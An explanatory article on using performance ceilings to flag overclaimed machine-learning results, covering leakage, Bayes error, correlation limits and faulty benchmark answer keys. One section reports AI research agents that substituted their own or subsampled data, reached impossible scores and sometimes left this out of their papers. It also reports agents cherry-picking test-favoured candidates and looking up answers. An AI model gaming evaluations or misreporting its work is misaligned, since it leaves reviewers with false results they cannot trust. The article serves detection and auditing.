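# Using performance ceilings to detect overclaimed AI results

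## How a limit on performance can expose a false claim

A performance ceiling is the best score that anyone can honestly reach on a task, under stated assumptions. The ceiling is below 100% when the outcome depends partly on chance or the answer key contains mistakes. A chip's speed also sets a ceiling for the computations that run on it. Investigators in finance, sport and machine learning compare reported results with these ceilings. A score above the ceiling is a flag that the result deserves investigation, but it doesn't establish error or fraud, because the ceiling itself may be wrong.

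### The 97% hit-song predictor

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) reported that a model could tell hit songs from flops with 97% accuracy, using listeners' heart activity. Thirty-three volunteers wore cardiac sensors while they listened to 24 recent songs that a streaming service had picked: 13 hits, each with more than 700,000 streams, and 11 flops. A commercial platform converted the heart data into a score called "immersion", which is supposed to capture attention and emotion. (Zak co-founded the company behind the platform, according to Scientific American's *Can Your Body's Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?*) Averaging over listeners left 24 rows of data, one per song, with two useful numbers in each row.

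A simple statistical model got 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops right. Twenty-four songs are too few to train anything more elaborate, so the researchers used software to generate 10,000 synthetic songs with the same statistical pattern as the real ones. They trained a machine-learning model on half of the synthetic songs and tested it on the other half, and it classified 97.2% of them correctly. Then they ran it on the 24 real songs, and it got 23 right.

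Neither test involved a new song. Researchers split data into a training part and a test part so that the test measures performance on cases that weren't used in training. Here the split came after more than 400 synthetic rows had been generated for every real song, so both parts came from the same 24 songs. This explanation fits well with the paper's final model, which put almost all its weight on a nearest-neighbour method. Such a method classifies a row by looking up the most similar rows in the training data, so it does well when the test rows are near-copies of the training rows.

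When a group at Princeton University corrected the error using the original data, accuracy fell to little better than random. The group also found that models could reach 100% accuracy on the synthetic data. The error is an example of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training or evaluation. Merritt and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no outside songs to test on and that the model might have overfitted, but the 97% figure still appeared in the abstract and the headlines.

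### Why the number was suspect in advance

A reader could doubt the result without seeing the data, because there was already experimental evidence that hits are hard to predict. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The experiment had two rounds, each with about 700 people in every world and about 1,400 in the group that saw no download counts.

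In effect, this reruns history eight times. The worlds started with the same songs, zero downloads and interchangeable crowds, so even someone who knew everything about the songs could not have predicted how the worlds' charts would differ, and they differed a lot. If we measure a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gives the example of the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of 48 in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. The charts diverged because a few early downloads attracted later ones, which made the early lead last.

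Music Lab does not supply a ceiling for the 2023 task, though. The researchers warned that their experiment differed from real markets in several ways, and they expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, which would make hits even harder to predict. But separating 13 known hits from 11 known flops, with streams ranging from 4,000 to 32 million, is probably easier than forecasting which of this week's releases will chart. Earlier attempts at prediction offer another rough comparison. *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability* (2026) cites work on more than 500,000 songs that predicted entry to the UK charts with about 80% accuracy, with the help of a "superstar" indicator. Hoda Khalil, a data scientist who spoke to Scientific American, had analysed more than 600,000 songs and found no significant correlation between acoustic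 features and popularity. A careful reader in 2023 could therefore have put the ceiling below 97% without knowing exactly where it was. That was enough reason to question the result, but it took the reanalysis to settle the matter.

Zak drew the opposite conclusion from his model's performance, saying in PsyPost's *Scientists use AI and unconscious brain activity to identify hit songs*, "Given our high accuracy I am confident that our results will replicate." Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, describe this habit in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. Researchers assume a mistake and keep adjusting a model when it does badly, but believe it when it does well, which is exactly when they should look for leakage. The pair came to the subject through studies that claimed to predict the onset of civil war with an AUC well over 0.9. They thought this should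 have sounded "facially impossible", and it also turned out to be the result of leakage. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

### The inference, and a case where the ceiling was exact

If a report claims performance above C, the estimated limit for honest work, then either the report or the estimate is wrong.

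*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests two AI systems on a task whose performance ceiling, C, was known, unlike the ceiling for hit songs. The systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, carry out a research project from idea to finished paper. They had to sort strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, and the experimenters secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would still disagree with every flipped label, so a legitimate score could not go much above 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had improperly used the test data.

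Five of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 scored above the cap, three of them at 100%. In all five, the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made itself, rather than peeking, and some of the finished papers did not mention this. Agent Laboratory had one run at 71%, just above the 70% cap, which used an undisclosed subset of the data, and another at 66%, which used synthetic data. The cap therefore exposed six of the seven runs with substituted data and missed the seventh, because a bogus result can still fall below the cap. Luo and colleagues had not designed the cap to detect this fault, and a score above it shows that something is wrong but does not identify the cause.

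How far a score lies above the ceiling also matters. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measured score; for an accuracy p measured on n independent test items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a cap of 80% and the full test set of 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. One of the five runs scored 80.30%, which an honest run could have reached by chance. A score of 100% is 50 standard errors above the cap. The formula also raises doubts about the hit-song study, even leaving aside the synthetic data. On 24 songs the standard error is about nine points, so the simple model's 69% lies within two standard errors of 54%, the score for calling every song a hit.

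### What the investigation may find

Investigators who follow up a flag may find a harmless bug or a miscalculated ceiling. The faults that matter most here are leakage, fabrication (reporting data or results that were never obtained) and cherry-picking (reporting the best of many attempts without saying how many there were). *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) compares cherry-picking to fishing dozens of times and reporting only the largest catch, and leakage to stocking the pond beforehand.

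When a score depends on leakage, other people can reproduce it with the original data and code, but it collapses once they redo the split or test on new cases. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, learning curves that are too smooth, and a model that never confuses one class with another as signs of leakage. Sometimes a single column of data causes the problem. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) describes models for predicting which engineering students would drop out, which reached an AUC of 1.00 in every round of testing. The paper treats this perfect score as a warning sign and identifies two variables, current enrolment status and a graduation marker, that effectively contained the answer. Without those two columns, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and wrongly predicted ones,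 fell from 1.00 to about 0.94.

A score below the ceiling doesn't show that a result is free of leakage, because many leaks never bring scores near the ceiling. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a comparison across 2,047 datasets, found that rescaling the data before splitting it, a textbook error, made no measurable difference to AUC. It also found that choosing among models by their test scores persistently inflated results.

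When a result is fabricated, the records show it. The raw data do not exist or do not match the description, and a rerun on the stated data gives a different number. The runs with substituted data were similar. The system really had obtained its 100%, but on data other than those it had been given, and finding this out required inspecting the code.

Cherry-picking is harder to detect because each reported number is real, and running the same code on the same test will reproduce it. The evidence is in the attempts that the final paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues demonstrated cherry-picking by giving AI systems five candidate projects to choose from, then reversing the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. When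 a language model audited such projects for all the faults the study covered, it judged 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

### Strong and weak ceilings

A flag raised because a result exceeds a ceiling is only as reliable as the ceiling. The most reliable ceilings come from mathematical proofs and physical limits, such as the number of operations a chip can perform per second. These fail when someone misapplies them, for instance by counting the wrong operations or treating a widely believed conjecture as a theorem.

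The cap in the coloured-shapes task was exact only because the experimenters had flipped the labels themselves. Normally, researchers have to estimate how much of an outcome is luck, and their estimate depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how far posts would spread on Twitter. Their best models explained less than half of the variance using only information available beforehand. Forecasters who can watch the early spread generally do much better, so a ceiling for one task is a poor guide to the ceiling for the other.

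Economic arguments are weaker still. If public information showed that a share would rise tomorrow, traders would buy it today and the opportunity would vanish, so large and steady trading profits should be rare. The usual measure of such profits is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. But how rare they are depends on how much traders compete and what each of them knows, and a trader with better information can legitimately exceed the limit this argument implies.

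Human records are the weakest kind of limit, since a record is only the best that anyone has done. They can still be useful when they are based on many comparable attempts. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) doubted a published finding that rounding the corners of web buttons and similar elements raised clicks by 55%. They had reviewed thousands of website experiments, where effects are typically under 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. The original test had 919 visits. Three repeats, each with at least 1.9 million users, gave increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. A best score set by a handful of human experts, on a task that few people have seriously tried, is based on far fewer attempts.

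### How often a flag is right

Four quantities describe a test that flags suspicious results:

- The detection rate, D, is the share of false results that the test flags.
- The false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest results that it flags.
- The base rate, B, is the share of all examined results that are false before anyone applies the test.
- The predictive value is the share of flagged results that turn out to be false.

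The predictive value is what an investigator wants to know, and Bayes' rule gives it from the other three:

predictive value = (D × B) / (D × B + F × (1 − B))

Suppose a test has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and an investigator runs it on 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false. It flags 40 of the 50 false claims and 47 or 48 of the 950 honest ones, so about 46% of its flags are right. The false alarm rate is the share of honest claims that get flagged, so a rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of flags are right. If 30% of the claims are false, the test flags 240 false claims and 35 honest ones, and about 87% of its flags are right.

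Kamitani and Shirakawa use the same rule in the form of odds, which is quicker to calculate mentally. They divide the detection rate by the false alarm rate, here 80/5 = 16, and multiply the prior odds by the result. Odds of 1 to 19 that a claim is false become 16 to 19, and odds of 3 to 7 become 48 to 7. They stress that lowering the false alarm rate can raise this ratio far more than improving detection, because the detection rate can never pass 100%. In the example with 5% false claims, perfect detection would raise the predictive value only from 46% to 51%, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 81%. The strength of the ceiling therefore matters a great deal. With a correctly applied proof, the false alarm rate is close to zero, so a flag is close to conclusive even where false claims are rare.

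Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) point out in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that companies running many web experiments can estimate the base rate of successful ideas from their own history. They apply such rates to a published test in which a new landing page appeared to raise conversions by 337%, based on 12 conversions among 75 visitors against 3 among 82. The result was statistically significant, but the test was so small that it had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. Even at the highest success rate in their table, one idea in three, the probability that the finding was false was 63%.

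The base rate of false claims in machine-learning papers seems to vary by field and may be high. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that systematic searches in many fields have found leakage in most of the studies sampled. Not every leak makes a claim false, but if half of the claims in such a field were false, a flag from the test above would be right 94% of the time.

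## Limits set by noise in the outcome

When the outcome depends partly on chance, the Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach from the given inputs. The performance ceiling for accuracy is 100% minus the Bayes error.

For a question with two possible answers, the derivation is short. Suppose that cases with a certain set of inputs turn out "yes" with probability p. A forecaster who predicts "yes" for them is wrong with probability 1 − p, and one who predicts "no" is wrong with probability p. The best policy is to pick the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. Averaging over all cases gives the limit:

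Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

Here is the calculation for five items:

| Chance of "yes" (p) | Best prediction | Chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 0 |
| 0.9 | yes | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | either | 0.5 |

The errors add up to 1.2, so the average is 0.24 and the best possible accuracy is 76%. This ceiling depends on the set of inputs, so a new input can raise it, but a better algorithm or more training data can't. Suppose a new variable splits the 50–50 cases into two equal groups, one with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.1. The chance of error on those cases falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the ceiling rises from 76% to 84%.

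### The margin for luck

The 76% is an average over many repetitions. On a single run through the five items, a forecaster who answers "yes" every time gets all five right with probability 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 22%.

Luck affects scores less on longer tests, but often still more than people expect. With a true ceiling of 90% and 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or three percentage points, so a score of 96% is only two standard errors above the ceiling. If an ideal forecaster has the same 90% chance of being right on every question, it will score 96% or more on about one test in 42. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is just under one point, and a score of 96% would be very hard to explain as luck.

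The chance of scoring well above the ceiling also depends on how the uncertainty is spread across questions. A test with 80 certain questions and 20 coin flips also has a ceiling of 90%, but a score of 96% or higher requires at least 16 correct guesses out of 20, which happens about 0.6% of the time. An investigator who knows the probability for each question can therefore set a tighter margin than the standard formula gives.

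*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) provides tests where those probabilities are known exactly. In one, a model reads a memo about a submitted paper and predicts whether it will be accepted. In another, it reads about a company's finances and predicts whether the company will default. A simulation generates the outcomes from a list of factors, some of them hidden, so the researchers can calculate p for every memo. They can then score a prediction by its probability of being correct instead of by the recorded outcome, so a "yes" on an item with p = 0.8 always earns 0.8. No model can exceed the ceiling on this measure, even by luck. The researchers gave some AI agents access to the test answers, and these agents could reach 100% on the recorded outcomes, often by looking them up. When scored against the exact probabilities, their average accuracy was below the ceiling.

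### Estimating the ceiling from disagreement

Outside a simulation, nobody knows p. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, proposed estimating it from how often people disagree. If 45 of 50 annotators label a picture "cat" and five label it "dog", then p is about 0.9 and the picture contributes 0.1 to the Bayes error. The estimate is the average contribution over all the pictures. The method needs neither a model nor the pictures, which makes it useful for medical records and other private data. If the probabilities are right, an estimate from 1,000 items will be within about two percentage points of the true Bayes error 95% of the time.

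Using too few annotators biases the estimate downward. An item with p = 0.5 should contribute 0.5, but with a single annotator it contributes zero because there is no one to disagree with. Two annotators agree half of the time, so on average the item contributes 0.25. This makes the accuracy ceiling too high, and an investigator who relies on it will miss some false claims. Ishida and colleagues showed how to remove this bias if we know which answer to each item is truly more likely. The item's contribution is then the share of annotators who chose the other answer, even if that share is above half, and the random errors cancel out on average.

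Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, worked out how large the bias can be when this extra information is missing. With m annotators per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for items with a clear answer, but only to 1/√m for items near 50–50. In an example with 10,000 images, 50 annotators per image and an assumed true Bayes error of at most 0.05%, they calculated a bias of at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier formula gave a limit of 56 points, which is too large to rule anything out.

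Ishida and colleagues also applied their method to the machine-learning conference ICLR. They adjusted reviewers' average scores to match the final decisions, then treated the adjusted scores as probabilities of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error was between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023, which implies a maximum accuracy of about 90% to 93%. A claim to predict the decisions from those scores with 98% accuracy would therefore warrant scrutiny. The ceiling could be higher for a program that also used the text of the reviews, because it would have more information.

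### The CIFAR-10 false alarm

Ishida and colleagues had hoped such estimates would reveal models that had overfitted to a test set, and their main experiment at first seemed to find one. It used images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. About 50 people had labelled each of the 10,000 test images for a companion dataset, CIFAR-10H. The researchers turned the ten classes into four two-way tasks: animals against artifacts, land against water or sky, odd against even class numbers, and the first five classes against the last five. They then compared the estimated Bayes error with the test errors of four image classifiers.

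The best classifier, a Vision Transformer, had an error below the estimated Bayes error in all four tasks, which should be possible only by luck. Ushio and colleagues, who used the animal task in their follow-up, put the model's error on that task at 0.05%, or five images in 10,000.

About 3% of the CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set, so Ishida and colleagues checked for overfitting with two other test sets. ciFAIR-10 replaces the duplicates with different images, and CIFAR-10.1 consists entirely of new images chosen to resemble the originals as closely as possible. The Vision Transformer did slightly worse on ciFAIR-10 and much worse on CIFAR-10.1, so it may have overfitted somewhat, but its error was still below the estimated Bayes error on both.

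The researchers attributed the remaining gap mainly to differences in how the two sets of labels were made. CIFAR-10's creators searched the web for each class name, shrank the pictures they found to 32 × 32 pixels and asked people to remove the mistakes, so the original labels derive from the full-size pictures. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions and had to choose among ten classes. This harder task led to more disagreement, which inflated the estimated Bayes error, set the accuracy ceiling too low and caused a false alarm. Having too few annotators can't explain the gap, because that would have lowered the estimate.

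As a check, the researchers rescored the model against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. Its error rose to about the estimated Bayes error or slightly above. This was bound to happen, because when labels are drawn this way, no classifier can on average have a lower error than the split in the votes allows. The check confirms that the ceiling was valid for a different task, predicting what people will call a blurry thumbnail, but it doesn't show how much of the original gap came from shrinking the images.

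### Later estimators

Ushio and colleagues corrected the estimate in 2025 with isotonic calibration. This method assumes only that the annotators rank the images correctly, from least to most likely to show an animal, even if their percentages are off. It sorts the images by the share of votes for "animal" and fits the rising sequence of probabilities that best matches the original labels. If 70% of annotators saw an animal in each of a group of images, and the original labels are all "animal", the fitted probability for that group will be close to 100%.

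The correction lowered the CIFAR-10 estimate to a far more reasonable level, but the estimate also depends on the technique. On a dataset of clothing pictures, a cruder method that sorts the images into 25 bins put the Bayes error well above an ordinary trained network's error, which would have caused another false alarm.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. If war breaks out in 1% of cases, a model that always predicts peace is 99% accurate. Researchers often report AUC instead, and Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended the method to the best achievable AUC. Let p and q be the probabilities for two cases drawn at random, and let θ be the overall share of positive cases. Then

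best AUC = 1 − average of min(p(1 − q), q(1 − p)) / (2θ(1 − θ))

The numerator measures how often the less likely case of a pair turns out positive while the likelier one turns out negative. If the five items in the table represent equally common types of case, θ is 0.76 and the best AUC is about 0.79. A reported AUC of 0.95 on that task would be a warning sign, even though it is an ordinary score on other tasks.

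Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so one way to test an estimator is to add noise deliberately. If a tester replaces a share s of the labels with coin flips, the Bayes error becomes s/2 + (1 − s) times its original value. Suppose the best known classifier has an error of 5%, which puts the original Bayes error between zero and 5%. With 40% coin flips, it must then lie between 20% and 23%, and an estimator that gives 30% has failed. The 2026 paper adapts this test to AUC. The test relies on the best classifier's reported error being accurate, which, as Dai and colleagues point out, is becoming harder to assume. An investigator can't validate a ceiling with the same suspicious score that the ceiling is meant to check.

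Many datasets have only one label per case, so there is no disagreement to measure. The usual substitute is to compare similar cases. If a case and its nearest neighbours often have different labels, the outcome is probably noisy. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several such estimators on simulated data with a known Bayes error, aiming for a 95% range narrower than five percentage points. The nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate, but it needed at least 1,000 samples per class, and 2,500 with only four input variables. Dai and colleagues found that in their peer-review and credit tasks the nearest-neighbour range often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, even with 4,000 samples. With many variables, the nearest case may not be very similar, and the method then counts real differences between cases as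 noise. This makes the ceiling too low, so genuine results get flagged. A study with 24 songs is far too small for this kind of estimate.

### The limit on correlations

Studies in psychology and medicine often report a correlation between two measurements, and random error in the measurements limits how high it can be. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. Random error increases the variance of each measurement but, if the two errors are independent, it adds nothing to the covariance between them. The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so

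highest expected correlation = √(reliability of first measurement × reliability of second measurement)

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) applied this limit to brain imaging research in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity, and prominent studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between this activity and scores on personality questionnaires. According to NIH slides summarising the argument, reliability was about 0.8 for the questionnaires and 0.7 for the scans, which gives a limit of √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Even if brain activity and personality were perfectly correlated, studies should not repeatedly find correlations above 0.8.

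The limit had made the correlations suspect, so Vul and colleagues sent out a survey asking how those in 55 articles had been calculated. For more than half of the articles, researchers had calculated a separate correlation for each of the thousands of small volumes, or voxels, in a brain scan, discarded those below a threshold and reported the average of the rest. Chance raises some correlations and lowers others, so this procedure favors voxels whose correlations were raised by chance, which inflates the reported average.

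A draft of the article described the correlations as often higher than "statistically possible". The published version describes them as "higher than should be expected", which is more accurate because the limit applies to the long-run value, and small samples vary widely around it. With 20 people and an expected correlation of 0.75, an honest study can easily get 0.85, and the 95% range extends to about 0.90. One correlation above 0.8 is little evidence of selection, but a literature full of them is hard to explain without it.

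The replies mostly disputed the diagnosis. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, a correlation has to reach about 0.68 to be significant, so every published figure will be large whether the true correlation is 0.6 or 0.2. On this account, the inflation would remain even if researchers stopped averaging over selected voxels. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate their results. They thought the argument was overstated and cast unfair doubt on standard tests for whether an effect exists, which can be valid even when the estimated effect size is not.

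Later evidence suggests that the limit of 0.75 was generous. *Neural responses to children's faces* cites an average fMRI reliability of 0.50 across many studies. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, that would lower the limit to 0.63. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* cites reliabilities between 0.13 and 0.37 for a social-cognition task that people repeated months apart, which lowers the limit to between 0.32 and 0.54. That range may be too strict for a study that takes both measurements on the same day, since some of the change over several months could be real. Measurements from one session can also share an error, for example if tiredness affects both, and then the formula no longer gives a strict limit.

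### Outcomes that happen only once

Researchers can't measure the same child's life twice or ask 50 annotators how it will turn out. They can instead look for the limit by giving many teams the same data and seeing how well the best team does. The Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) did this with a survey that had followed American children from birth. Using 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected up to age nine, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested the final predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

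The organisers measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average outcome. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert. If someone reported an R² of 0.6 for grades from the same data, there would be good reason to look for leakage, because none of the 160 teams came close to that.

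A score above the best in the competition would not prove leakage, because the true ceiling may be higher. The teams had far more variables than families to learn from, so they could all have missed real patterns. In Dai and colleagues' simulations of the peer-review and credit tasks, methods trained on 50 examples fell furthest short of the ceiling when the memos contained the most information, which was also when the ceiling was highest.

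New variables could raise the ceiling. The survey data stopped at age nine, and a forecaster who knew about a later illness, a change of school or a parent's new job would face an easier problem. Dai and colleagues could measure such effects exactly by hiding information. The Bayes error rose when they removed the assessment of a paper's novelty from the memos, and rose again when they removed the assessment of its technical validity. Adding variables lowers the error. Someone who beats the Fragile Families results with tax or school records faced a different ceiling, so the first thing to compare is the list of inputs.

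### The irreducible error of language models

Language models have a limit of a similar kind. During training, a model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is lower the more probability it gives to the token that actually follows. Loss falls as developers spend more computing power, usually along a smooth curve known as a scaling law:

loss = E + A / (computing power)^α

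The constants E, A and α come from fitting the curve to a series of models. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tested what happens to this limit when the test leaks into the training data. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text to which they had added between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. Without any copies, the estimated irreducible error on the test set was 3.594, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 36 equally likely tokens. With a single copy, almost all of the models had an error below that estimate. With 316 copies, the estimate fell to 0.0347, which means that the models could predict almost every token. This advantage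 disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which shows that the models had memorised the text.

According to the fitted curve, training on one copy of the test lowered the loss more than infinite computing power would have. But the curve is an extrapolation from five small model sizes, with one training run for each combination of size and number of copies. The limit of 3.594 also applies only to that body of web text. A model trained on text with more mathematics could reach a lower loss without seeing the test, so a loss below the limit would not by itself show that some other model had seen it.

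Accuracy was a much less sensitive indicator of contamination. Models trained on ten copies or fewer solved barely more problems than uncontaminated ones, and scores jumped only at around 100 copies. Checking accuracy alone would therefore have missed a model that had already passed its theoretical limit. Longer training on fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination on the loss.

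## Limits set by wrong answer keys and faulty tests

A benchmark can also have a ceiling below 100% because of mistakes in the grading. The answer key may be wrong about a question, or a grading program may reject solutions that work. If a share e of the items has such a fault, someone who gets everything right will be marked wrong on those items and score 1 − e. On a test of 1,000 questions with 60 wrong answers in the key, that score is 94%.

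Lucky agreement can add a little. If g is the chance that a solver gives the answer the key wants on a faulty item, then

ceiling = 1 − e + e × g

The value of g depends on the fault. When the right answer is clear and the key is wrong, g is zero for an expert. When two answers are equally defensible and the key accepts only one, g is one half, and the ceiling in the example rises to 97%. When none of four options is right and the solver picks at random, g is one quarter and the ceiling is 95.5%. A grading program can also be too lenient and pass incomplete solutions, which inflates scores but doesn't lower the ceiling.

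### Agreement with the wrong answers

Checking the faulty questions separately is a more sensitive test than the total score, and it can detect a model that had access to the answer key even if it scores well below the ceiling. Suppose a model gets 90% of four-option questions right and its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. It should then give the key's wrong answer on about 3.3% of the faulty questions, or two of the 60. If it does so on 30, it probably had access to the key.

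Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, studied this kind of agreement in small neural networks. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits after deliberately giving some of the pictures wrong labels, then measured M, the share of mislabelled pictures for which a network repeated the wrong label. They estimated the chance level from how often the network gave that same wrong answer to other pictures of the same digit, and corrected for it:

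excess agreement = (M − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

For the model that matched 30 of 60 wrong answers, this is (0.5 − 0.033) / (1 − 0.033), or 0.48. The researchers also used a measure from information theory, which rose as the networks memorised their training labels. It stayed near zero on new pictures with freshly drawn wrong labels, because the networks had no way to reproduce random errors they hadn't seen.

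The errors in a real answer key are not random, because people made them. A model may make the same mistakes because they are natural ones, or because it learned them from similar people. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They corrected the labels in a standard training collection and retrained older systems without changing their design. Scores rose by several points on test sets they had not relabelled, which suggests that the old systems had been copying annotators' errors. The fair comparison is therefore with people or models that can't have seen the key, since their rate of agreement with it also includes the shared mistakes.

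### MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 5,700 of its questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark contains an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they analysed had errors. The overall error rate puts the ceiling at 93.5% if solvers never match the key on faulty questions, or about 95.1% if they guess among four options on those questions.

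The best models have reached this range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 92.7% on MMMLU, a version of the benchmark in 14 other languages, and lists 92.6% to 93.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Translation may have added or removed faults, so the ceiling for MMMLU could be a point or two higher or lower. But a model that scored 98% would have to match the key on most of the faulty questions, which would need an explanation.

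Once models get this close to a ceiling, errors in the answer key can also decide which one ranks first, because a model can lose its place for a right answer that was marked wrong. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review suspicious items in their word-sense benchmark, then changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best models score around 95% on the corrected version, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable.

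Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions meant to be at the limit of expert knowledge, which makes them difficult to check. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers. That implies a ceiling of about 71% on those questions. The ceiling for the whole exam is probably higher, because other subjects may have fewer errors. In a June table from R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on the whole exam without tools and 64.5% with them, and Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools.

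The total scores are therefore not suspicious, but a model could have seen many of the answers and still score 65%. Results on the faulty questions would be more informative, because most of the exam asks for a short exact answer instead of a choice between options, so a model has little chance of matching a wrong official answer by luck. For the version with tools, Anthropic instead blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview appeared to have retrieved it from such a source.

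### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Coding benchmarks usually grade a solution by running tests on it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers per task, and filtered out those that seemed unfair.

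By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. OpenAI called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" for any model or human to solve.

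The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details missing from the report. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked functionality beyond what the report described. One task from the mathematics library SymPy is based on a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three although the report describes only one.

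If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The engineers did not audit the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those consistently, so it must at least be possible to pass their tests.

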